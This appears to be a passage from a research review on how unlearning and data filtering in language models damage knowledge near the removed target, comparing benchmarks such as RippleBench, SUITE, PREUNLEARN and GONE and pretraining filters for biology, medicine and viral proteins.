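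The size of the gap also depends on the axis, and is substantially smaller when plotted against cosine distance than against rank. The team explains that rank exaggerates fine differences between topics that are all very close to the seed. However, stretching an axis only moves points sideways and cannot by itself change a difference in accuracy. The grouping of topics probably matters too. The first group by rank contains each seed's closest neighbour, even if the two aren't very similar, while the first group by cosine distance contains only topics with high similarity scores. If damage is heaviest on the most similar topics, the cosine group will show more damage and the gap to WMDP will shrink.

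The workshop version drew a stronger conclusion from its rank-based curves. Its final section describes "sharp discontinuities rather than smooth gradients" and reports that damage followed the label "is a WMDP topic" more closely than any continuous distance, although its introduction describes gradual decay for most methods. The later version keeps the gradual decay as its main result and treats the gap as a separate finding. Both descriptions can be true of one curve if there is a jump between the WMDP questions and their neighbours, followed by a slow recovery. But the jump also coincides with the switch from WMDP's questions to the generated ones, so it is weaker evidence of an abrupt change than the sudden losses that Thakral and colleagues found in image generators, using the same test for all the neighbours.

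### What human raters could confirm

The later revision includes four checks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In all, 61 workers gave 5,249 responses. Many WMDP topics are too specialised for these workers, so the team kept only questions that a language model had rated as easy. They also repeated the whole procedure on 100 school subjects, such as photosynthesis and the Second World War. All figures in the table are percentages of correct responses.

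| Task | School topics | Easy WMDP topics |
|---|---|---|
| Pick which of two topics is closer to the seed | 43.1 | 61.7 |
| Answer a question with the source facts shown | 71.0 | 75.8 |
| Answer a question without the facts | 46.3 | 47.6 |
| Match an article to its topic | 90.1 | 85.2 |
| Match a question to its seed topic | 84.6 | 95.8 |

The overall figures in the first row are low partly because workers could call the two topics equally close or say that they didn't know. Workers agreed with the search ranking in 85 to 97 per cent of cases when one topic came from the first ten ranks and the other from much further out. Agreement fell to about 50 per cent, the level expected by chance, when both topics were distant, for instance when one was between ranks 100 and 250 and the other was beyond rank 500.

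This supports a rough division into near and far, and the team recommends comparing broad bands of distance rather than single ranks. If the order beyond rank 100 is close to random, average damage will look flat there whether real damage has levelled off or keeps falling with real distance. The human data can't distinguish between these possibilities, and lay workers may have missed distinctions that a biologist would see.

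The second check tested the questions by showing workers the source facts. This raised accuracy by about 25 points or slightly more, so the facts usually contain the answer. Workers still got 25–30% of the questions wrong, which may be due partly to carelessness and partly to badly written questions.

Accuracy in this check didn't fall with distance from the seed, and the team concludes that question quality can't explain the gap beside the target. But the check compared generated questions only with each other, and the other side of the gap consists of WMDP's questions. The result does make the rest of the curve more credible, because a decline in question quality with distance could otherwise have caused its shape. People checked little of the hardest material because the filter removed it.

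### One question at several distances

WMDP's biology topics are close to one another. Many are pathogens, and their lists of neighbours overlap heavily. Excluding the seeds, the test places questions on the distance scale 2,727,494 times but uses at most 352,961 distinct questions, so each question appears at least 7.7 times on average. An article on a respiratory virus might be at rank 60 for influenza and rank 700 for a plant toxin.

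Unlearning removed all the seed topics together, so a neighbouring topic's distance to its closest seed probably matters most. RippleBench instead counts the topic's loss at every rank where it appears. Suppose every topic within 50 ranks of some seed loses 20 points and all other topics lose nothing. If a quarter of the topics at rank 700 for one seed are within 50 ranks of another, the curve will show a loss of 5 points at rank 700, even though the damage stops at rank 50.

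The team says it chose this method deliberately because it is simple and makes interventions easy to compare. It could instead have kept only each topic's smallest distance. The comparisons are fair in one respect, because every method faces the same overlaps. The absolute reach of the damage is much less certain, because some of the loss that persists beyond rank 50 may belong to topics that are close to another seed.

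The overlaps also make the curve look better supported than it is. Counting one wrong answer eight times adds no new evidence, and neighbouring points on the curve share many questions. Even with 2.7 million placements, a smooth curve can depend on a modest number of articles.

### Does the method or the model set the curve?

The RippleBench team repeated part of the experiment on three other open models, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. They report nearly identical curves of lost accuracy and suggest that how the damage spreads depends on the unlearning method rather than the base model. If so, a developer could measure a method's damage on one model and expect similar damage in others.

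The team tested only two of the eight methods on more than one model. It tested ELM on Llama and all three additional models. For RMU, the graph's caption mentions four model families, but the experiment's description lists only Llama and Zephyr. The claim is therefore reasonably well supported for ELM, weakly supported for RMU, and untested for the other six methods, which have results on only one model.

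An independent test gives some reason for doubt. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) used a language model to help write 100 safe biology questions on topics close to WMDP's. They tested unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B on these questions, on MMLU as a whole, and on MMLU's school and college biology questions. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

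| Model | Method | All of MMLU | School and college biology | Near the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | none | 60 | 75 | 100 |
| | RMU | 40 | 38 | 26 |
| | ELM | 54 | 66 | 48 |
| Zephyr-7B | none | 59 | 72 | 98 |
| | RMU | 58 | 69 | 47 |
| | ELM | 53 | 46 | 28 |

ELM preserved nearby biology better than RMU on Llama, but the order was reversed on Zephyr in all three columns. After unlearning with SimNPO, another method in the same study, accuracy near the target was 67 per cent on Zephyr, the highest of five methods, but 29 per cent on Llama, the fourth highest.

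Differences in damage between unlearned models may come from the settings rather than the base model. Diamant and colleagues used published RMU weights for Zephyr but chose their own settings for Llama. Their RMU version of Llama lost 20 points on MMLU, while the one that Che and colleagues made from the closely related instruction-tuned model lost only 5. A ripple curve measured on one unlearned model therefore describes the method with those settings, and may not carry over to another team's version, even if that team used the same method on nearly the same model.

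The two studies also disagree about the topics closest to the target. RippleBench's models kept much of their accuracy there, while those of Diamant and colleagues lost between 50 and 74 points with RMU or ELM. There are only 100 of the newer questions, only language models checked the biology, and scores of 98 and 100 per cent before unlearning suggest that the questions were easy for the original models. But Diamant and colleagues asked for questions that copied the style and technical depth of WMDP, whereas RippleBench's read like questions about an encyclopedia. The damage may depend on how a question is written as well as on its subject. If so, neither rank nor cosine distance between Wikipedia articles accounts for everything that puts a neighbouring topic at risk.

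## Do other graded tests of language models show the same decline?

Several teams have tested language models at more than one distance from the target, using different topics and ways of choosing neighbours from those in RippleBench. In most cases, as on RippleBench, the knowledge nearest the target is damaged most. Results differ at greater distances, and in some tests the damage stops declining after the first step. One benchmark also separates closeness in meaning from shared words and sentence forms, and some of the damage is linked to shared wording.

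### One extra level

The simplest addition to the usual pair of scores is a set of questions on subjects similar to the target. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) used such a set to compare five ways of erasing 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, baseball and uranium. For Harry Potter, the similar-domain questions cover *The Lord of the Rings* and Marvel. MMLU again measures general knowledge.

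MEMIT and AlphaEdit are methods for editing individual facts. PISCES, the team's own method, uses a sparse autoencoder to find the parts of the weights that encode a concept and rewrites only those. All figures in the table are percentages of the original model's score.

| Model | Method | Target | Similar domain | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 |
| | AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 |
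| | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 |
| | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 |
| | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 |
| | AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 |
| | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 |
| | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 |
| | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 |

The similar-domain score is lower than the MMLU score in all ten rows. The clearest case is ELM on Llama, which kept 98.2 per cent of the MMLU score but lost more than a quarter of the score on similar subjects.

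Part of the gap comes from the format of the questions. The similar-domain questions need a written answer, so a model that has lost everything scores close to zero, while a model that guesses on MMLU still gets a quarter of the answers right. If the original model scored 60 per cent on MMLU, only 35 of those points would be above guessing. Gemma after MEMIT would score about 34 per cent, so it would have lost roughly three quarters of the points above guessing, compared with a loss of 62 per cent on similar subjects. The same correction also reverses the order for AlphaEdit on both models. In the other seven rows, the loss is still clearly larger on similar subjects.

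One extra level can't show the shape of a decline, but it costs only one more set of questions.

### Three levels and 100 forget sets

Su, Shah and Le (2026) varied the target much more widely in *PREUNLEARN*. They grouped Wikipedia passages into ten domains by text similarity and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each domain. For every forget set, they measured the damage at three levels: the forget set itself, other passages from the same domain, and passages from the other nine domains.

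They repeated this with two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and three algorithms: plain gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. NPO is a more restrained variant of gradient ascent. UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the probabilities of the unwanted words.

The main measure was perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. In all six combinations of model and algorithm, perplexity rose most on the forget set, less on the same domain and least on the other domains. Gradient ascent multiplied Qwen's perplexity on the forget set by 12.85, while NPO and UNDIAL multiplied perplexity there by only 1.05 to 1.65.

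Su and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions based on the passages to check whether Llama had lost facts as well as fluency after gradient ascent.

| Level | Perplexity multiplied by | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4 | 52.1 | 9.3 |
| Same domain | 3.49 | 57.9 | 54.3 | 3.6 |
| Other domains | 2.31 | 59.0 | 56.2 | 2.9 |

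To compare forget sets, they define a collateral damage ratio. If unlearning multiplies perplexity by r_f on the forget set and by r_e on an evaluation set, the ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{\log r_e}{\log r_f}$$

The logarithm of a perplexity is the model's average error per token, so the ratio divides the extra error on other text by the extra error on the target. A value near 0 means the removal was narrow. A value of 1 means error rose as much on other text as on the target, and a value above 1 means it rose more on other text.

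With natural logarithms, the three rises in the table become 1.60 for the target, 1.25 for the same domain and 0.84 for the other domains. Dividing by the target's rise gives ratios of about 0.78 for the same domain and 0.52 for the other domains. By this measure the removal was not narrow, because the rise on unrelated text was about half the rise on the target.

Dividing the falls in accuracy by the 9.3-point fall on the forget set gives 0.39 for the same domain (3.6/9.3) and 0.31 for the others (2.9/9.3). The removal therefore looks roughly twice as narrow when measured by accuracy as when measured by perplexity. The effect on perplexity shrinks at each step away from the forget set, while the effect on accuracy shrinks sharply outside the forget set and then hardly changes, with only 0.7 points between the same domain and the others.

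Both calculations divide one average by another. Su and colleagues define their ratio for each pair of sets, and averaging those ratios can give a different result. They also report slightly different perplexity figures elsewhere for the same model and algorithm (5.20, 3.80 and 2.42), which would give ratios of 0.81 and 0.54. Neither point changes the contrast between the two measures.

One likely reason for the contrast is that all the passages come from Wikipedia. Gradient ascent trains a model to predict encyclopedia prose badly, which could raise perplexity on every other article without removing any facts about its subject. A level made up of novels or news reports would have tested this. The accuracy figures are also limited because they measure the side effects of a removal that mostly failed. The model still answered more than half the questions about the forget set.

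The ratio is also unstable when a removal is weak. If perplexity on the forget set rises by only 5 per cent, an extra 1 per cent on the evaluation set adds about 0.2 to the ratio.

### Predicting the damage beforehand

Su and colleagues then tried to predict the ratio before unlearning. They described each pair of forget set and evaluation set with 80 features, such as passage length, variety of vocabulary and the distance between the two sets' average embeddings. They trained three kinds of statistical model on the results for nine domains, each time leaving out one domain and predicting its results from the others. They used the tenth domain as a final test.

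Predictions were often good. The best of the three models explained between 53 and 87 per cent of the variation when one of the nine domains was left out of training, and between 58 and 89 per cent on the tenth domain. But which model was best varied, and nobody could have known in advance which one to use. For gradient ascent on Qwen, for example, the three models explained 75, 50 and 26 per cent of the variation in the tenth domain.

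The results are less clear on how well the method ranks pairs from safest to riskiest. Su and colleagues report rank correlations of up to 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL. In a separate experiment on Llama that also left out one domain at a time, their full set of features reached only 0.54 for gradient ascent and 0.59 for UNDIAL. They don't explain the difference, so it is safer to rely on the lower figures.

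That experiment helps show how much of the damage distance explains. With only the features that compare the two sets' average embeddings, the rank correlation was 0.43 for gradient ascent, 0.35 for NPO and 0.60 for UNDIAL. Using all the features raised the first two to 0.54 and 0.56 and left UNDIAL about the same. The distance between average embeddings was also the strongest single feature, with greater distance predicting less damage. Semantic distance therefore helps predict damage, but for gradient ascent and NPO it leaves a good deal unexplained.

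A developer could predict the damage from a new forget set before unlearning it, but only after training the predictor on many earlier unlearning runs with the same model and algorithm.

### Sixteen levels around one disaster

Peleg and colleagues' SUITE benchmark has the finest scale of any test discussed here except RippleBench. It covers four targets of 25 facts each: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. The forget test uses direct, reversed and indirect questions about each fact, with many rewordings, and counts a fact as forgotten only if no version elicits it.

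The retain side has levels numbered 0 to 15, each with 25 test questions. For the Challenger disaster, level 0 covers the shuttle itself, apart from the accident. Level 1 covers the loss of the shuttle Columbia, level 2 the Apollo 1 fire and level 3 the Chernobyl accident. The Hindenburg is at level 8, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill at level 11 and the Apollo 11 mission at level 14.

A language model proposed this order and people checked it. It mixes several kinds of closeness. Columbia resembles Challenger as a vehicle and as an accident, while Chernobyl resembles it as a disaster of the same year. A taxonomy of space missions would be unlikely to put Apollo 11 further from Challenger than an oil spill, as this order does. The scale is best read as a rough ordering, with level 0 clearly closest.

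Peleg and colleagues first used several methods to train Llama-3.2-3B on a coarser dataset, modelled on an older benchmark. Its forget questions all ask for the facts directly, and its retain questions come only from levels 1 to 5. In the table, PDU treats balancing forgetting and retention as a constrained optimisation problem. JensUn trains the model towards a refusal, and JensUn++ is the team's improved version. The first column of figures shows the percentage of target facts that the model still revealed, and the others show percentage accuracy.

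| Method | Target facts revealed | Level 0 | Levels 1–5 | Levels 6–15 | Same sentence form | Shared words | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 44 | 36.0 | 47.6 | 36 | 70 | 86 |
| GradDiff | 16 | 0 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 6 | 42 | 64 |
| NPO | 96 | 16 | 20.8 | 38.0 | 26 | 58 | 85 |
| PDU | 92 | 12 | 24.0 | 34.0 | 20 | 64 | 87 |
| RMU | 100 | 0 | 37.6 | 44.8 | 34 | 56 | 84 |
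| JensUn | 12 | 0 | 36.0 | 43.2 | 24 | 64 | 88 |
| JensUn++ | 4 | 0 | 32.0 | 43.2 | 36 | 70 | 87 |

GradDiff, the gradient-difference method from the biology experiments, got no question right on level 0. Neither did RMU, JensUn or JensUn++. A model made to forget the accident could no longer say when the shuttle first flew. (The original model got only 11 of the 25 questions right, so there was not very much to lose.)

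The methods differ beyond level 0. RMU, JensUn and JensUn++ lost at most about 4 points there, so their losses dropped abruptly after level 0. GradDiff lost about 60 per cent of its correct answers both on levels 1 to 5 and on levels 6 to 15, so its losses stayed roughly level. Only NPO's losses declined fairly steadily, from 28 to 15 to 10 points. All these patterns are harder to interpret because the training data protected levels 1 to 5 but not level 0.

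A plot of raw accuracy would be misleading here, as on RippleBench, because the original model already scored higher on levels 6 to 15 than on levels 1 to 5.

### Damage that follows words

The columns for sentence form and shared words cover control questions like the earlier ones about Usain Bolt and the Challenger Deep. These questions are far from the accident in meaning, so a test organised only by semantic distance would place them among its distant controls or leave them out.

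Such a test can miss damage triggered by the form of a single word, which Peleg and colleagues found with RMU. They tested each method on ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger", including which company makes the car of that name. The model trained with RMU answered all ten with gibberish. When they wrote "challenger" instead, it gave plausible answers, though many were wrong.

Other results for RMU fit the same explanation. On direct questions, which name the shuttle, the model revealed only 4 per cent of the target facts. This rose to 80 per cent when indirect questions, which leave out the name, were included, and it was 100 per cent on reverse questions, where "Challenger" is the answer. So the model had apparently learned to break down at the capitalised word "Challenger". Since questions about the shuttle tend to name it, the score of 0 on level 0 probably reflects damage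 to how the model handles that word.

JensUn++ also scored 0 on level 0, but it kept its full 70 per cent on questions with shared words. The model could distinguish the shuttle from other things named Challenger but still refused to answer questions about the shuttle's first flight, which looks like real semantic damage. The two methods would fall at the same point on a ripple curve, though apparently for different reasons.

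Sentence form had a wider effect. GradDiff kept about 17 per cent of its correct answers on questions that copied the form of the forget questions, compared with 39 per cent on levels 6 to 15. JensUn kept 67 per cent on the copied form and 91 per cent on those levels. PDU and NPO also lost a larger share on the copied form than on distant topics. With these four methods, a model could be more likely to lose its correct answer to a question about a sprinter than to one about a space station, because of how the sprinter question began.

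Diamant and colleagues, whose questions copied the style of WMDP, found much heavier damage near the target than RippleBench did. SUITE makes it more plausible that question style contributed to their result, but it doesn't settle the matter because the targets and most of the methods were different. RippleBench has no controls for wording, so a model could do worse on an article because the article shares technical terms with a pathogen, and the article would still count as a semantic neighbour.

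Controls of this kind also help to show why a removal damages other knowledge. If the damage occurs wherever a name appears, the developer can add harmless uses of that name to the training data. If it affects facts that are related in meaning, the developer has to mark more carefully which of those facts should stay.

### What better training data changed

Peleg and colleagues tested this remedy by retraining every method on SUITE's own training data. This data adds reverse questions to the forget side. On the retain side, it adds level 0, levels 6 to 10, general knowledge and examples of both wording controls. The test questions differ from the training questions, and levels 11 to 15 appear only in the test. The table gives the percentage of target facts revealed and the average accuracy over the whole retain test. The original model's average accuracy on the retain test was 51.1 per cent.

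| Method | Facts revealed, coarse data | Facts revealed, SUITE data | Retain, coarse data | Retain, SUITE data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 16 | 4 | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 96 | 12 | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 92 | 36 | 39.5 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 100 | 100 | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| JensUn | 12 | 0 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 4 | 0 | 47.1 | 50.5 |

The finer data increased forgetting for every method except RMU and retention for every method except NPO. GradDiff's retained accuracy rose 21 points with no change to the algorithm. It looks far worse than JensUn on the coarse data, but the two are 4 points apart on the finer data. A comparison of methods on one dataset can therefore largely measure how well each handles a badly drawn boundary between what to forget and what to retain.

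When the team left the sentence-form questions out of the training data for JensUn++, its retained accuracy fell from 50.5 to 48.5 per cent. Leaving out the shared-word questions lowered it by only 1 point, perhaps because the level 0 questions already contain the name "Challenger". These differences are small and come from single runs on one topic.

The finer data didn't remove the damage at level 0. The team then unlearned all four targets one after another in three models, using the five best methods. The losses below are averaged over those methods and given in points of accuracy, with the share of the original score in brackets.

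| Model | Level 0 | Levels 1–10 | Levels 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.8 (38%) | 5.1 (12%) | 5.9 (10%) |
| Ministral-3-3B | 16.8 (44%) | 9.8 (24%) | 13.2 (22%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.5 (41%) | 10.5 (25%) | 15.0 (27%) |

All three models lost about two fifths of their correct answers on the closest level. Beyond that level, the losses did not meaningfully shrink with distance. The most distant levels lost slightly more points than the middle ones and about the same share of the original score. Training on levels 1 to 10 directly protected scores on those levels, which may have hidden a decline in losses with distance. Even so, two of the models showed considerable damage on levels 11 to 15, and neither had been trained on questions about those topics.

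Individual methods differ widely from the averages. On Qwen, NPO lost about 31 points on both level 0 and levels 11 to 15, while JensUn lost less than 2 on either. The Salem witch trials have no level 0, so the first column covers only three of the four targets.

### Steps in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph offers another way to define neighbours. It records facts as links between things, such as a film, its director, the director's country and that country's capital. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) built a benchmark mainly from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, with everyday associations from a second graph, ConceptNet. One hop is one link of any type, so hops reach much more distantly related things than the "is a" links of a taxonomy do. For example, three hops lead from a film to a capital city.

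GONE uses these distances differently from the other tests. Its two- and three-hop questions measure leakage by checking whether the model can still use a forgotten fact as a step in a chain of reasoning. To measure collateral damage, which they call loss of locality, Dahal and colleagues use a retain set that contains only facts more than three hops from the target and excludes related types of fact. If the target is a prize that someone won, the retain set may include the person's birthplace but not where the person received the award.

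The strict separation prevents a correct answer on the retain side from giving away the forgotten fact, but it also leaves out the neighbourhood where the other tests find most of the damage. GONE grades leakage and reports a single average retain score for everything beyond that neighbourhood, so it can't confirm or refute a decline.

Another problem with the locality score is that it measures how closely the wording of an answer matches the expected answer. For Llama-3-8B, it rose from 0.728 before unlearning to 0.938 after NPO. Unlearning can hardly have taught the model new facts, so the training probably made its answers shorter or closer in form to the expected ones. That improvement could easily hide some loss of knowledge.

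Dahal and colleagues also tested their unlearning method, NEDS, on RWKU, an older benchmark that scores facts close to its targets. On GONE with Llama-3-8B, NEDS completely erased the target from answers to direct questions and kept locality at 0.698, slightly below the original. On RWKU, accuracy fell more on the neighbouring facts (from 90.7 to 57.7 per cent) than on the target (from 79.6 to 50.9 per cent).

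NEDS normally protects neighbours by training on them, but in the RWKU experiment it had only general material to retain, so the comparison puts the method at a disadvantage. The comparison also reveals a more serious weakness in the locality score, which did not indicate that neighbours without this protection could lose more than the target.

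## How have scientific and security classifications been used?

RippleBench and SUITE use a search tool or a language model to choose the target's neighbours. Specialists already maintain classifications of scientific subjects, living things and cyberattacks, and several teams have used these in removal experiments. The teams have mostly used the classifications to sort material into a few groups, such as the target, adjacent subjects and everything else, rather than to measure how far apart two concepts are.

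### Where does biology end?

*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) describes an early attempt to remove a whole science, biology. Doshi and Stickland defined the field using Wikipedia's category tree, collecting articles from four categories (branches of biology, biological concepts, eukaryote biology and biology terminology) and their subcategories to a depth of four. They drew the retain set from history, philosophy and concepts in physics, to a depth of three.

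A link in this tree means only that editors filed one category under another, which is much looser than "is a". Four steps down from "branches of biology" can lead to a kind of cell or to a person. The biology collection therefore included biographies of biologists. Doshi and Stickland kept such articles on purpose, to see how well unlearning works on untidy data.

They unlearned this collection with RMU and with LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model on retained text. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy on biology questions fell from 69.6 per cent to 11.7 with LLMU and 13.6 with RMU. Both scores are below chance because the models often failed to answer. When the LLMU model answered, it was right 57 per cent of the time, so it may have kept much of its biology knowledge, though it may also have answered the easier questions. Average accuracy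 on the MMLU subjects outside biology fell from 64.1 per cent to 60.7 with LLMU and 54.6 with RMU, but this average doesn't show whether a subject closer to biology, such as chemistry, lost more than a distant one, such as law.

Deciding which MMLU subjects count as biology also takes judgement, and two other teams have treated the same subjects very differently. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine and keep biology. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats.

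| MMLU subjects | Doshi and Stickland | Rathi and Radford | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| School and college biology | target | keep | keep, scored separately |
| Virology, medical genetics | target | target | in neither retain score |
| Anatomy, clinical knowledge, college and professional medicine | target | target | keep, as general knowledge |
| Nutrition, human ageing | target | not in the medical set | keep, as general knowledge |

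These choices are all reasonable because the teams wanted to remove different things. But losing knowledge of anatomy would count as success in two of these studies and as collateral damage in the third. Damage to biology knowledge can be compared between studies only if they list the same subjects.

### Biology and three of its neighbours

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) used a tidier Wikipedia classification. An automatic classifier sorts articles into 64 topics in four broad groups: culture, geography, history and society, and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). The team gave each article only its highest-scoring topic. Biology made up 3.7 per cent of the text.

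They then trained small models (254 million parameters) from scratch and compared three ways of keeping biology out. The weak filter deletes the articles labelled as biology. The strict filter also deletes medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, the topics most likely to contain biology under another label.

The third way, the team's own, is selective gradient masking. It deletes nothing and instead confines biology to a small part of the network that the developer can later remove. In each layer, the team reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

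1. When the model reads a biology article, only the reserved part learns from it.
2. For a tenth of the other articles, the reserved part is off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
3. The remaining articles train the whole network in the usual way.

At the end, the team sets the reserved part to zero. They hope this also removes biology learned from articles with other labels, because once the reserved part handles biology, an unlabelled passage about cells should mostly update that part too. In a separate experiment that removed Spanish from a bilingual model, unlabelled Spanish text did mostly update the reserved part.

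The models were too small for a useful test with questions, so the team measured loss, meaning how badly a model predicts held-out articles. To make the losses easier to interpret, they trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted a curve relating loss ℓ to training compute C:

$$\ell = \alpha\,C^{-\beta}$$

If a model ends with loss ℓ*, an ordinary model would have reached that loss with compute C* = (α/ℓ*)^{1/β}. The compute penalty is 1 − C*/C₀, where C₀ is the compute the full ordinary model used. A penalty of 38 per cent on chemistry, for example, means that an ordinary model could predict chemistry articles as well as this model with 38 per cent less compute.

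| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history and society | −10% | −15% | 5% |

(For gradient masking on general knowledge, Shilov and colleagues give 6 per cent elsewhere in the same paper.)

The 7 per cent in the weak filter's column is the clearest sign of a ripple. This model was trained on the same medicine, chemistry and earth science texts as the ordinary model, but predicted them worse because it had been trained on no biology articles. The true effect is probably larger, because all the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones got extra training on the remaining text. That extra training improved their results on general knowledge. It also covered the adjacent subjects, but results there still got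 worse and ended 17 points behind general knowledge.

The strict filter's 67 per cent reflects a wider target, because the team deleted those subjects deliberately. The loss therefore does not measure how far the removal of biology spread.

Gradient masking is harder to rank. At any given loss on the adjacent subjects, it had forgotten more biology than either filter, which Shilov and colleagues consider its main advantage. Among the finished models, however, the weak filter is much narrower, with a penalty of 7 per cent on the adjacent subjects against 38 per cent for gradient masking. In return, gradient masking removes more biology. Its 99 per cent penalty on biology leaves the model equal to an ordinary model trained with a hundredth of the compute, whereas the weak filter's 95 per cent penalty leaves it equal to one trained with a twentieth.

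That last figure is a slight extrapolation, since the smallest model used to fit the curve had about 1.8 per cent of the largest one's compute. Small differences in the other figures also call for some caution, because loss falls slowly as compute grows, and a small change in loss therefore corresponds to a large change in compute. This may be why replacing 3.7 per cent of the text appears equivalent to 10 per cent more training on general subjects.

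The classification has 64 topics, but the test uses very few of its distinctions. Biology has ten sibling topics under STEM. The team averaged three of them into one score and left the others out of the general score, so neither score covers physics, mathematics, computing or engineering. The average also can't show whether performance fell more in medicine than in earth science.

The team also used judgement, probably sensibly, rather than the tree to choose which topics counted as adjacent. In a second experiment, the target was "military and warfare", and the related topics were history, transportation and biography. History and transportation are siblings of the target in Wikipedia's classification, but biography is under culture. The team reports much the same pattern for this target as for biology.

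### Separating medicine from biology

A filter that deletes whole articles always deletes some harmless text too. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered single tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. They targeted medicine, and biology was the closest subject they wanted to keep.

The experiment's definition of medicine mostly follows the topics in medical examinations. It includes symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology, immunology and neurology, and excludes non-medical biochemistry and genetics, animal behaviour, epidemiology and psychiatry. The list was made for this one experiment and has no levels, so it can be used to classify a sentence as medical or non-medical, but not to measure how far the sentence is from the boundary.

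To label tokens, the researchers had a language model pick out the sparse autoencoder features that concern medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it was next to a medical token and activated one. They used these labels to train a small classifier, which then marked the medical tokens throughout the training text. In one version of the filter, the new model receives the marked tokens as input but is not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces each marked token.

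The argument for filtering individual tokens rather than whole documents is that ordinary web pages mix subjects. A document classifier marked 18 per cent of pages as medical, but only half of the tokens in those pages were medical, while about 77 per cent of all documents contained at least one medical token. Document filtering therefore discards much non-medical text and still leaves medical text in many of the documents it keeps.

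With the placeholder version, the largest models (1.8 billion parameters) only reached a level in medicine that an unfiltered model would reach with less than a 7,000th of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about a thirtieth. On the scale that Shilov and colleagues use, a thirtieth is a penalty of about 97 per cent, close to the penalties from their own two filters. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical examination questions.

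Rathi and Radford describe their graph of MMLU scores as showing a slight reduction in biology and no effect on other sciences or on subjects outside science. Elsewhere they report no noticeable loss on any retained subject, so the drop in biology can't have been large. Token filtering did no better than document filtering on these retained questions. It did do better in a different test, on models with 521 million parameters, in which the share of tokens removed ranged between 3 and 50 per cent. For the same damage to medicine, token filtering left the models better at predicting biology papers than document filtering did.

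The biology papers in that test came from bioRxiv, a preprint server, and the team first took out their medical content. This keeps the two scores separate, but it also removes the material where the subjects overlap most.

O'Brien and colleagues chose a much smaller target and scored related biology separately. For that score they used MMLU's high school and college biology questions, which they call relevant but benign, and left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with WMDP.

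Their strong filter uses the blocklist alone throughout training. The weak filter adds a second check by the classifier in the final phase. These names don't correspond to the weak and strict filters for Wikipedia, which differ in the subjects they cover. The table gives percentages of correct answers. The WMDP column covers only biology questions that other models could not guess from the answer options.

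| Model | WMDP biology | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 44.8 |

The team plots the benign biology score beside the other general tests and describes the effect on general capabilities as minor. Its firmer claim, that there was no apparent net loss, covers only abilities outside biology. The MMLU averages can't establish whether the filter harmed benign biology knowledge, because they include virology, which the filter could be expected to damage.

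This pipeline may also harm knowledge of ordinary biology. Shilov and colleagues note that its classifier has 98 per cent recall but only 44 per cent precision, which means it catches nearly all the documents it should, but more than half of those it flags are false positives. Since the classifier receives only documents that the blocklist has already flagged, many of these false positives are probably about biology or medicine.

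### Families of viruses

The closest published use of a biological taxonomy involves models of proteins instead of text. A protein language model reads a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and learns by predicting hidden letters. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models on about 49.5 million sequences, with viral proteins removed to varying degrees. The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters and followed ESM-2, a widely used design.

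They identified viral proteins with NCBI Taxonomy, a standard classification of organisms, and built four filters. Each filter removes everything the one above it in the table removes, and more.

| Filter | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and others) | 130,503 | 0.26% |
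| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

Only the third filter corresponds to a single branch of the taxonomy. The first two remove whole families, selected using a separate database of hosts. A whole family counts as human-infecting if the database lists a human host for it. The fourth filter adds proteins with similar sequences, regardless of descent. The filters therefore run from narrow to wide, but they don't widen by moving up the taxonomy one level at a time.

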